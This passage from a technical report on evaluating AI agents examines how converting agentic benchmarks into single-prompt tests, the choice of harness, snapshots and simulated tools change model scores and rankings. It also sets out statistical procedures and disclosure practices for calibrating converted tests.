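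The items were ordinary test questions, not converted agentic tasks, but converted tasks would need the same calibration, which required first running the agentic benchmarks on the other 13 models. The weights are specific to one benchmark and the settings of those runs, so a change of harness could make them wrong. An average error of almost 4 points is also too large to separate models that are 2 or 3 points apart.

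Ranking agents on a benchmark is easier to defend than estimating how capable they are, because it requires fewer assumptions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that even a complete agentic benchmark gives a biased estimate of ability, because of unrepresentative tasks, faulty grading and the choice of harness. For example, Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the order of the 19 agents, with a rank correlation of 0.958.

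Conversion is more likely to change the ranking of models than a few faulty tasks are, because it may remove the work that separates two models. On SafeActBench, for example, the gap between converted and agentic scores is 43 points for DeepSeek and 69 for GLM. Ranking models by converted scores therefore requires evidence that their gaps are similar, and a high average correlation for other models is not enough.

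A claim about one component skill doesn't require the agentic score. GLM-5.2's judgements show that it can apply the rules in those cases when it has all the records, whether or not it would find them in a run. The converted score is more useful for diagnosis. If a model judges actions well but rarely completes the full task, its developer should look first at how the agent finds evidence and builds its actions.

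### Harness effects on the agentic score

The size of the gap also depends on which agentic score the evaluator uses. *From Evidence to Action* compared each model's associated harness with Inspect on the same 570 interactive cases, running every case three times. The table gives success rates in percent and differences in percentage points.

| Model | Associated harness | Inspect | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
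|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6 | 58.4 | +4.2 (−0.7 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7 | 56.0 | +4.7 (0.0 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.9 | 53.5 | +4.4 (1.1 to 7.9) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 62.1 | 59.3 | +2.8 (−1.2 to 6.8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6 | 35.4 | −6.8 (−11.2 to −2.5) |

Only the intervals for DeepSeek and GLM exclude zero, and the two effects have opposite signs. Using the harness effect measured on DeepSeek to correct GLM's score would therefore move it in the wrong direction.

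Small average differences can also hide larger changes in which cases a model solves and how it fails. Qwen's result differed between its two harnesses on 134 of the 570 cases, counting a case as solved if at least two of its three runs succeeded. On single-action tasks, GLM failed about equally often in both harnesses but in different ways. In ZCode it acted before it had enough evidence in 66 percent of cases and almost never failed to act. In Inspect it acted too early in 29 percent and took no action in 37 percent.

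Some model and harness pairings produce much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues tested four models with each of four harnesses. The table gives the average score over four attempts for two of the models and two of the harnesses, on the 45 SWE-bench tasks and the 75 long planning tasks in LOCA-Bench.

| Model | SWE-bench, Codex CLI | SWE-bench, OpenCode | LOCA-Bench, Codex CLI | LOCA-Bench, OpenCode |
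|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 | 50.7 | 31.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 | 87.0 | 21.0 |

On the SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek led in Codex CLI and MiniMax led in OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax led in Codex CLI and DeepSeek led in OpenCode. A ranking based on converted scores could therefore match the agentic ranking in one harness but not the other, so an evaluator who reports that a converted test predicts agentic performance has to name the harness.

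Studies disagree on whether the harness affects scores as much as the model does. *How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) found that choosing the best harness raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suited some models better than others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that changing the harness moved a model's score on 100 SWE-bench tasks by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model in a fixed harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that across a broad set of benchmarks, differences between models were 5.2 times as large as differences between harnesses.

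The choice of models explains at least part of this disagreement. The 100-task study used three models chosen for their similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which left little room for a model effect. The model would matter more in a comparison of weak and strong models. In practice, the main concern is whether the harness could reverse the order of the models being compared, as it did in six of nine comparisons in the 100-task study.

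Chance variation between runs can also look like a harness effect. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13 percent of tasks in the median comparison, and so did rerunning with the same setup. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26 percent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, one pair of harnesses differed by a statistically significant 3.4 points in one run, but the difference was no longer significant when Liu and Han combined two runs.

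Some pairings of model and harness did show real effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, but the difference was less than 2 points on the larger set.

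### Other ways the agentic score can move

Epoch AI describes how an agentic score depends on the harness, the prompt, the execution environment, the grader and the service through which evaluators reach the model. It reports that changing the harness alone changes the score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and a standard one. Some services also return empty or shortened replies, which a grader may count as the model's mistakes.

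Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. These are different goals, so an evaluator who calibrates a converted test against one kind of score shouldn't use it to predict the other.

A faulty grader can pass an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of these tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. For those tasks, the correct result is an unchanged database, which an agent can also produce by doing nothing.

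The same paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means the grader passes a run only when the agent has succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks Zhu and colleagues checked, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

If a converted score and an agentic score differ, the agentic one isn't automatically right. Having a model explain in a single turn why the airline must refuse the change might test its knowledge of the rules better than using a grader that passes an agent for doing nothing. Running an agent that does nothing takes little effort and gives the evaluator a baseline for the other scores.

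### Equal totals on different tasks

Two nearly equal scores can come from success on different tasks, as an example in EgoUseBench shows. Both versions in that example are agentic, so it isn't evidence about single-turn tests, but the statistics it illustrates apply to any two versions of the same tasks.

In the offline version, the agent receives the complete recording and the person's requests before it starts. In the live version, while the agent works, the recording arrives in eight-second pieces and the person may change the request. The model Qwen3.5-27B completed 83 of the 200 tasks offline and 82 live. The table below adds up the published results for each type of task.

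| | Passed live | Failed live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed offline | 56 | 27 | 83 |
| Failed offline | 26 | 91 | 117 |
| Total | 82 | 118 | 200 |

Moving to the live version lost 27 successes and gained 26, so 53 outcomes changed even though the total fell by only one.

To find the uncertainty, give each task a value $d_i$ of −1 if the model lost it, +1 if it gained it, and 0 if the outcome stayed the same. With $b=27$ losses, $c=26$ gains and $n=200$ tasks, the average change is

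$$\bar d=\frac{c-b}{n}=\frac{26-27}{200}=-0.005$$

or a drop of 0.5 percentage points. Because $d_i^2$ is 1 for a changed task and 0 for any other, the variance of $d_i$ is about

$$s^2=\frac{b+c}{n}-\bar d^{\,2}=\frac{53}{200}-0.000025\approx0.265$$

The standard error of the average is $\sqrt{0.265/200}$, or about 3.6 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

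$$-0.5\pm1.96\times3.64\approx-0.5\pm7.1\text{ points}$$

The live score could therefore plausibly be from 7.6 points lower to 6.6 points higher. Chen and colleagues got almost the same interval, −7.5 to 6.5, by repeatedly resampling the recordings.

This calculation pairs the results by task, since both runs covered the same tasks. Treating the runs as unrelated samples would widen the interval to about ±9.6 points. The paired interval's width depends mostly on how many outcomes changed. For GPT-6.1 Terra, only 16 changed (5 tasks lost and 11 gained), and its difference of 3.0 points had an interval of about ±3.9.

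McNemar's test, a common significance test for paired results, is used to check whether the split between losses and gains is more uneven than coin tosses would plausibly produce. With 27 losses and 26 gains, the difference is not significant. But that doesn't show that the versions are equivalent, since a real difference of 5 points could easily produce such a result.

To show equivalence, an evaluator has to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and check that the data rule out anything larger. A standard method requires the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within that margin on either side of zero. For a margin of 5 points, Qwen's interval of −6.5 to 5.5 is too wide. If outcomes kept changing at this rate and the true difference were zero, a test would need about 900 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence.

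Even if the two versions were proven to have equivalent average scores, they could still differ on individual tasks. Qwen lost 22 tasks and gained 16 where the person revised the request, but lost 2 and gained 7 where the agent could ask which object the person meant. These opposite shifts are small enough to be due to chance, but real shifts like these could cancel out in the total, and they would matter to a company whose customers revise their requests more often than the people in the benchmark do.

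Some of the 53 changes would probably have occurred even if the same version had run twice. If every task had an independent 41 percent chance of success, about 97 of the 200 outcomes would differ between two identical runs. Real agents are more consistent than that, because some tasks are easy for them and others are hard. But each version ran only once per task, so we can't tell how many changes came from the difference between the versions.

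### A procedure for calibrating a converted test

An evaluator who can afford some agentic runs can use them to check what the converted test measures.

1. Choose the claim and the margin. For a ranking, decide how small a difference between models matters.
2. Draw a random subset of tasks before looking at any results. If the tasks fall into distinct types, draw from each. A subset of easy tasks, or of tasks that happen to be cheap to run, may have a different gap from the rest.
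3. Run every model on the subset in both formats. Fix the harness, time limit and number of attempts, and repeat at least some runs unchanged to measure ordinary variation.
4. Report the paired gap for each model with its confidence interval. Give the number of tasks passed in both formats, in only one and in neither, and count invalid replies separately.
5. Test whether the gap differs between models.
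6. Rank the models by their converted scores only if the differences between the gaps are too small to change the order.

The fifth step needs its own calculation. Let $c_{im}$ and $a_{im}$ be 1 if model $m$ passes task $i$ in the converted and agentic formats, and 0 otherwise. For two models, compute

$$D_i=(c_{i1}-a_{i1})-(c_{i2}-a_{i2})$$

for every task. The average of $D_i$ estimates $g_1-g_2$, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $D_i$ divided by $\sqrt n$. With more than two models, the evaluator can resample whole tasks many times and see how much the gaps vary relative to each other.

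On the 100 SafeActBench tasks, the gaps for DeepSeek and GLM in Inspect differ by 26 points. The published intervals give a rough uncertainty of ±15 points if we treat the two gaps as independent. The difference is too large to be chance, so the judgement scores are not a sound basis for ranking these two models.

If a test finds no significant difference between models' conversion gaps, that doesn't show the gaps are equal. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking rules in five harnesses. One model was the most compliant of the four when the harness included a reviewer, at 93.6 percent, and the least compliant when the model had to search for the policy, at 82.1 percent. Yet the overall test of whether harness effects differed between models gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which the researchers call suggestive but not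 conclusive.

The number of tasks limits how small a difference the procedure can detect. Liu and Han calculated that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between harnesses only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about 80 percent of the time. Testing a conversion may require more tasks, because converting can change more outcomes than switching harnesses does. If outcomes changed as often as in the Qwen example, a comparison on 200 tasks would detect a difference of about 10 points 80 percent of the time.

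If the gaps differ, the evaluator can subtract each model's measured gap from its converted score on the full set. The corrected score is at least about as uncertain as the gap. If each gap is known only to within 10 points, the corrected scores can't separate two models that are 5 points apart, and the evaluator has to run more of the agentic tasks.

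## Shared harnesses, simulated tools and benchmarks with both formats

Even an evaluator who converts most tasks needs a harness, because checking a converted test against agentic scores takes at least some agentic runs. The basic loop is short, and the version below simplifies one from *Custom Agents*, part of the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software.

```
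messages = [instructions, task]
repeat up to 30 times:
    reply = ask_model(messages, tool_descriptions)
    add reply to messages
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run_tool(tool call)
        add result to messages
score the environment
```

In the refund run, the closing line ends this loop because it contains no tool call. Taking out the repetition and the call to `run_tool` would turn the loop into a single-prompt test, so conversion removes only a few lines of the harness.

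Most of the work is building the environment behind `run_tool`. For the refund task, someone has to write five functions and a small set of records for them to read and change, and restore the records before each run. That might take an afternoon. Building a copy of a working website or a desktop computer takes far longer, and the loop doesn't reduce that work.

### One loop for every model

Mini-SWE-agent keeps `run_tool` simple by offering only one tool, a command-line shell. According to SWE-bench's *mini-swe-agent*, the code that runs the loop is about 100 lines of Python. Willison (2026) puts the agent at about 9,000 lines in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, so the smaller figure doesn't cover everything an evaluator installs.

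The model writes its commands as ordinary text, so the harness also works with models that have no special format for tool calls. Each command runs in a separate process, so changing folders in one command doesn't affect the next, but this design lets an evaluator send the commands to an isolated container by replacing a single function. The harness never shortens the history, so the record of a run is exactly what was in the model's context.

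Even with so little software, Gemini 3 Pro solved 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's "Bash Only" leaderboard uses this loop to make models easier to compare. According to SWE-bench, comparing models is hard on the original leaderboard because it accepts any system, from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them.

A shell suits tasks that consist of files and programs, but it is a poor fit for phone apps or web pages that the model has to see. To use a shell for the refund task, an evaluator would have to turn the five functions into commands. A loop that never shortens its history will also exceed the model's context window if the task is long enough.

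Inspect has a ready-made agent with more features, based on a widely used pattern called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* recommends it as the baseline for judging more complex agents, because it is surprisingly difficult to design one that does better across varied tasks. Its options show how much a few lines of a harness can change a test:

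- The model has to call a `submit` tool to finish. Models sometimes announce a tool call without making it, which would end the simple loop above. Inspect instead asks the model to continue or submit.
- The evaluator can allow several attempts. The model then learns from the scorer that its answer was wrong, which a real customer-service agent might not find out.
- The harness can repeat a request that a content filter has blocked. This helps in a test of ability but would distort a test of how often a model refuses.
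- When the history fills the context window, the agent stops by default. It can also summarise the history or drop about 30 percent of it and carry on.

An evaluator may not have to write any of this, because UK AISI lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations for Inspect. Inspect can also run external agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI.

Another option is to take an existing coding agent and change only the model. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Task Success* with TAE-Bench, a set of 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. They ran 27 models in one fixed version of OpenCode, with its own tools switched off so that every model had to use the same 27 tools. The benchmark cost about $12,000, including task design and annotation, or $2.33 for each of the 5,157 model-task pairs.

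They also used the runs to measure how efficiently a model gathered evidence. For each task, people listed the facts and intermediate results that could support an answer, and a program checked which tool calls produced them. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both answered correctly, but two of Sol's three steps produced new evidence, compared with two of DeepSeek's 15. A single-prompt version that supplied the evidence would have hidden this difference. The measure can underrate a model that explores in a useful way nobody listed, and making the lists takes a lot of human work.

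### One connection to many benchmarks

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reduces the work of connecting agents to each benchmark's environment. An agent needs only one function that accepts a task and returns the agent's responses. The leaderboard's software starts the environment, spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, and records the costs and model calls. Kapoor and colleagues report that this cut benchmark setup time to hours.

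A shared harness still needs maintenance. When OpenAI removed one setting from the interface for o3 and o4-mini, several agents stopped working. Some providers also replaced a model's weights without changing its name. Kapoor and colleagues paid to run a ready-made agent for τ-bench, then discovered from its logs that it contained leaked test data and had to discard the results.

Their system lets each agent keep its own prompts and tools, so most of its scores measure a model and its harness together. They also built a general-purpose agent and used it on three of the nine benchmarks.

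A different design makes the benchmark itself a tool server. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, so any agent that supports MCP can take the test. The server is only about 95 lines long because it reuses existing tools for analysing environmental maps. The benchmark has 16 tools and 103 tasks.

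MCP also lets a server supply background data and prompt templates. Diaz-Ireland and colleagues deliberately left these out because, with the state already in context, an agent could read it instead of choosing the right tool.

Such a conversion could hide a model's failure to call a tool, as one of their tasks shows. The agent has to compare two Spanish provinces, Murcia and Córdoba, as sites for storing carbon dioxide. A single call to the comparison tool returns 68.5 and 68.4 percent, practically a tie. All nine models failed the task, mostly because they never made the call. If the prompt had contained the two figures, the models would have had little to do except state the result.

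Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, connected seven benchmarks in this way. They tested ten models with only the tools meant for each benchmark, and again with the tools from all seven. The table gives scores for four of the models on three of the benchmarks. In each pair, the first score is with the benchmark's own tools and the second is with all the tools. MathHay tests mathematical reasoning over long documents.

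| Model | BrowseComp | τ²-Bench | MathHay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.0 → 27.4 | 60.0 → 32.0 | 64.0 → 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.2 → 23.1 | 49.0 → 48.0 | 32.0 → 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.0 → 8.9 | 50.0 → 46.0 | 61.3 → 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.0 → 19.4 | 55.0 → 54.0 | 34.7 → 33.3 |

On τ²-Bench, GPT-5 fell from first to last among these four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed on that benchmark and improved on BrowseComp. Li and colleagues attribute such gains in web search to agents using tools from other benchmarks. In one case, an agent found the details of an AI model by querying a catalogue of models, whereas an agent with only a search engine found very little.

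Giving an assistant many tools may be more realistic, but it changes the task, because the score also depends on how well the model ignores tools it doesn't need. A shared connection therefore shouldn't automatically expose every tool to every task, unless choosing among them is part of the test.

### Whether one harness is fair to every model

Zhu and colleagues argue that comparing models requires a unified framework, because a score always reflects the harness as well as the model. They draw an analogy to aircraft wings, which engineers test under the same conditions in a wind tunnel rather than on two different aircraft.

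Their proposal would standardize how the harness calls the model, stores the history and reads tool calls. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and rules for success. The framework would apply only to comparisons between models, so companies could keep improving their own agents. It would have numbered versions because models and tools change quickly.

They reject a product such as Claude Code as the common harness because its developer has adapted it to the company's own models. Another company's model might do badly only because the software doesn't suit it. Running every model in the same neutral harness can cause the same problem, since a model that works better with another format for tool calls will still lose points.

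*UniACE*, a later framework with the same lead author, provides evidence of this. It moved seven benchmarks into a common harness but kept their original rules for success. The table compares some of its scores with those published for the original software.

| Task set | Model | Original harness | Common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
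| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained on the database tasks largely because the original software had failed to read many of its actions. On the τ-bench retail tasks, it overtook the newer GPT-4o by 27 points. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or put them in the wrong format. If so, the shared harness made GPT-4o look much weaker than it was.

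The common harness also changed safety scores. On Agent-SafetyBench, the share of safe interactions fell from 31.2 to 21.0 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and from 37.3 to 22.9 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. Based on the logs, more of the models' tool calls appear to have worked, including harmful ones, so the original harness may have made these models look safer by failing to carry out their actions.

UniACE describes its harness as a stated condition of the test and doesn't claim to have removed harness effects. This position is easier to defend than claiming that every remaining difference comes from the model. A common harness makes a comparison repeatable, and running part of the test in a second harness helps show whether the ranking depends on the first.

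Small adjustments for particular models can make a comparison fairer. In GeoNatureAgent, Llama 4 models write tool calls in Python-style syntax while the other models use a different format, so Diaz-Ireland and colleagues wrote a separate parser for Llama 4. Using one parser for every model would have kept the software identical, but the test would then have measured syntax as well as the choice of tools.

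### Frozen copies of websites

Snapshots are stored copies of web pages that a benchmark uses in place of the live web, so every model has access to the same material. The test is still agentic because the agent searches, reads results and decides what to do next.

UniACE provides snapshots of the reference pages for two sets of research tasks, one from the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL) and one from MultiAgentBench. The researchers collected the pages each benchmark lists as sources and checked the copies by hand. The table gives the scores.

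| Task set and model | Original software | UniACE, live web | UniACE, snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5 | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| BFCL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| MultiAgentBench, Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o mini | 84.1 | 30.6 | 68.3 |

All four scores were 7.0 to 37.7 points higher with snapshots than on the live web. The logs contain several explanations: some live pages had disappeared, some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and others returned enough advertising and boilerplate to use up the model's token budget. On the BFCL tasks, snapshots cut Qwen's average input from 126,900 to 16,900 tokens and its average run time from 42.8 to 1.7 seconds.

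The snapshots also changed which pages were available and how the text looked, so the gains don't measure the effect of an unreliable web alone. The choice of pages probably made the tasks easier, because a collection made from the reference sources leaves out much of the irrelevant material a real search would return. This is a partial form of oracle leakage, even though the agent still has to search.

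Snapshots also changed the gaps between models. Gemini's lead over Qwen shrank from 46.5 to 19.5 points, while GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama grew from 4.3 to 35.0. Designers can reduce the leakage by including many plausible but unhelpful pages. Regular checks against the live web would show when the copies are out of date, but a snapshot cannot test how an agent handles a page that has just changed.

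### Simulated tools

A simulated tool returns a result without contacting the real service. It is often an ordinary program with a small database, as in τ-bench. For the refund, `issue_refund` would check whether the payment had settled, add a record and return a new number. A later call to `list_charges` would read the same database, so the results would agree. A real payment system might time out or go down for maintenance, but a simulator does so only if someone has programmed it to.

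Writing such programs for hundreds of services takes too long, so some designers have a language model make up the tools' results. ToolEmu, from 2023, gives a model the tool's description, the agent's call and the earlier steps, and asks for a plausible reply. Its purpose is to find dangerous agent behaviour without risking real damage. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 percent of the failures it found could also have happened with real tools.

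StableToolBench, from 2024, addresses the instability of an earlier benchmark that relied on thousands of online services, many of which later changed or stopped working. It stores real replies and reuses them when an agent makes the same call again. If there is no stored reply and the service doesn't answer, a language model generates a reply.

Simulated tool results can contradict each other. In the refund task, the model simulating the tools might return two charges of 48 dollars at the first step and only one when the agent checks again. It might also accept a malformed call that the real system would reject, or reveal what the agent should do next. Plausible results are therefore weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. A better check is to repeat some of the runs with the real tools and compare both the individual results and the agents' success rates.

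### Benchmarks with both formats

Some benchmarks contain single-turn and multi-turn parts, but the parts rarely use the same tasks. BFCL is one such benchmark, and UniACE ran four models on both of its parts in the same harness. Users contributed the requests in the live set shown in the table.

| Model | Single turn, standard set | Single turn, live set | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.1 | 83.0 | 57.5 |
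| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.4 | 77.6 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.8 | 81.4 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8 | 71.8 | 27.3 |

DeepSeek beat Qwen by almost 4 points on the live single-turn set but trailed it by 33 points on the multi-turn set. The two sets use different tasks, so task content rather than format could explain some of the reversal.

A "single-turn" task in UniACE has one user message, but the model may go through the loop several times before it answers. The models averaged between 2.4 and 6.7 steps on these tasks, so an evaluator who runs the same questions as one prompt with one reply is giving a different test.

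*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses two tracks. It mainly studies steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, but it also tests models with ordinary written instructions. In the single-turn track, the model must decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no tool fits. If it asks or declines correctly, a scripted message supplies the missing detail or tool, and the model must then make the call. The multi-turn track uses 600 BFCL conversations in which the tools run. The table gives success rates with written instructions.

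| Model | First decision | Decision and follow-up call | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.7 | 45.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 20.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.5 | 24.5 | 9.5 |

The order in the last column is the reverse of the order in the first. These are small, older models with very low multi-turn scores, and the tracks use different tasks, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading models. But it illustrates why a benchmark shouldn't average its two tracks into one score. The follow-up call adds little work and improves on a single question because it tests whether the model can use the information it asked for.

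Older benchmarks provide closer comparisons. *InterCode* (2023) tested models on the same database questions with one attempt and with up to ten, running their queries and showing them the results between attempts. GPT-4's success rate rose from roughly a tenth to about three quarters. The prompt did not describe the database's tables, so the model had to guess their names when it had only one attempt but could look them up in the interactive version. The run also ended as soon as an answer was correct, which gave the model more help than a real user could offer.

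*ScienceAgentBench* (2024) tests whether models can write programs that analyse scientific data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about twice as many tasks when it could run its program and correct the errors as it did from a direct prompt. Both results are too old to show what current models can do, but the comparison is still useful because the tasks and final scoring were the same whether or not the model could see its program's output.

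Spider 2.0, another database benchmark from 2024, has a full version in which agents explore databases and project files. Its text-only variants supply descriptions of the database in the prompt, as in the state-in-context conversion. The variants don't contain exactly the same tasks as the full version, so the difference between their published totals doesn't measure the effect of conversion.

### From office tasks in one prompt to office agents

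Two benchmarks of professional work moved towards longer agentic runs after their first release. OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations. The model received a request and any reference files and produced finished work, such as a report or spreadsheet, which experts compared with a professional's. OpenAI described the test as one-shot because the model could not get feedback from a client and revise its work. Some models could run code to produce the files, so one-shot did not always mean a single reply without tools.

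The company Artificial Analysis later ran GDPval tasks in its own agent loop, with a shell and web access, and used a language model to compare the results. Both the judge and the harness differed from OpenAI's, so the scores can't show how much the added tools helped.

In Mercor's first APEX benchmark, also from 2025, models wrote answers to professional problems and were given the relevant documents. In APEX-Agents, from 2026, the agent works in a simulated workplace with files and office software, and has to find the information itself. The tasks are also new, so a lower score than on the first APEX may come from harder work, stricter grading or the need to search. Mercor could separate these causes by putting the files needed for some APEX-Agents tasks in a prompt and grading both versions the same way.

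### What to disclose about a conversion

A published score should come with enough detail for others to repeat the test. Epoch AI does this well for its agentic SWE-bench runs. It reports using 484 of the 500 tasks, including one with corrected tests, and estimates that leaving out the other 16 changes GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points. It also gives the token limits and explains that a model must submit its current work on the first turn after exceeding them.

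A benchmark that converts tasks should report:

- the original tasks, the full converted prompts, and any tasks left out because they didn't fit the format
- the information added to each prompt, and whether anyone used the solution to select it
- what "single turn" means, including whether the model can use tools before answering
- the number of attempts, the limits on time and tokens, and what happens when a model reaches them
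- the scoring rule, the share of invalid replies, and any repairs the software makes to them
- the exact model version, the provider and the settings, since a provider can block a request or change how a tool call has to look
- the harness and its version for every agentic score shown beside a converted one
- the date and selection of any snapshots, or the model that invents tool results and how often its results matched those of the real tools
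- the results of both formats on a matched sample of tasks, for each model

The last item requires the most resources, and an evaluator who lacks them should say that the relation to agentic scores is unknown. Any later change to the prompts, tools or grader should get a new version number. Zhu and colleagues recommend against comparing scores across versions, a rule that the hardware benchmark MLPerf already has.
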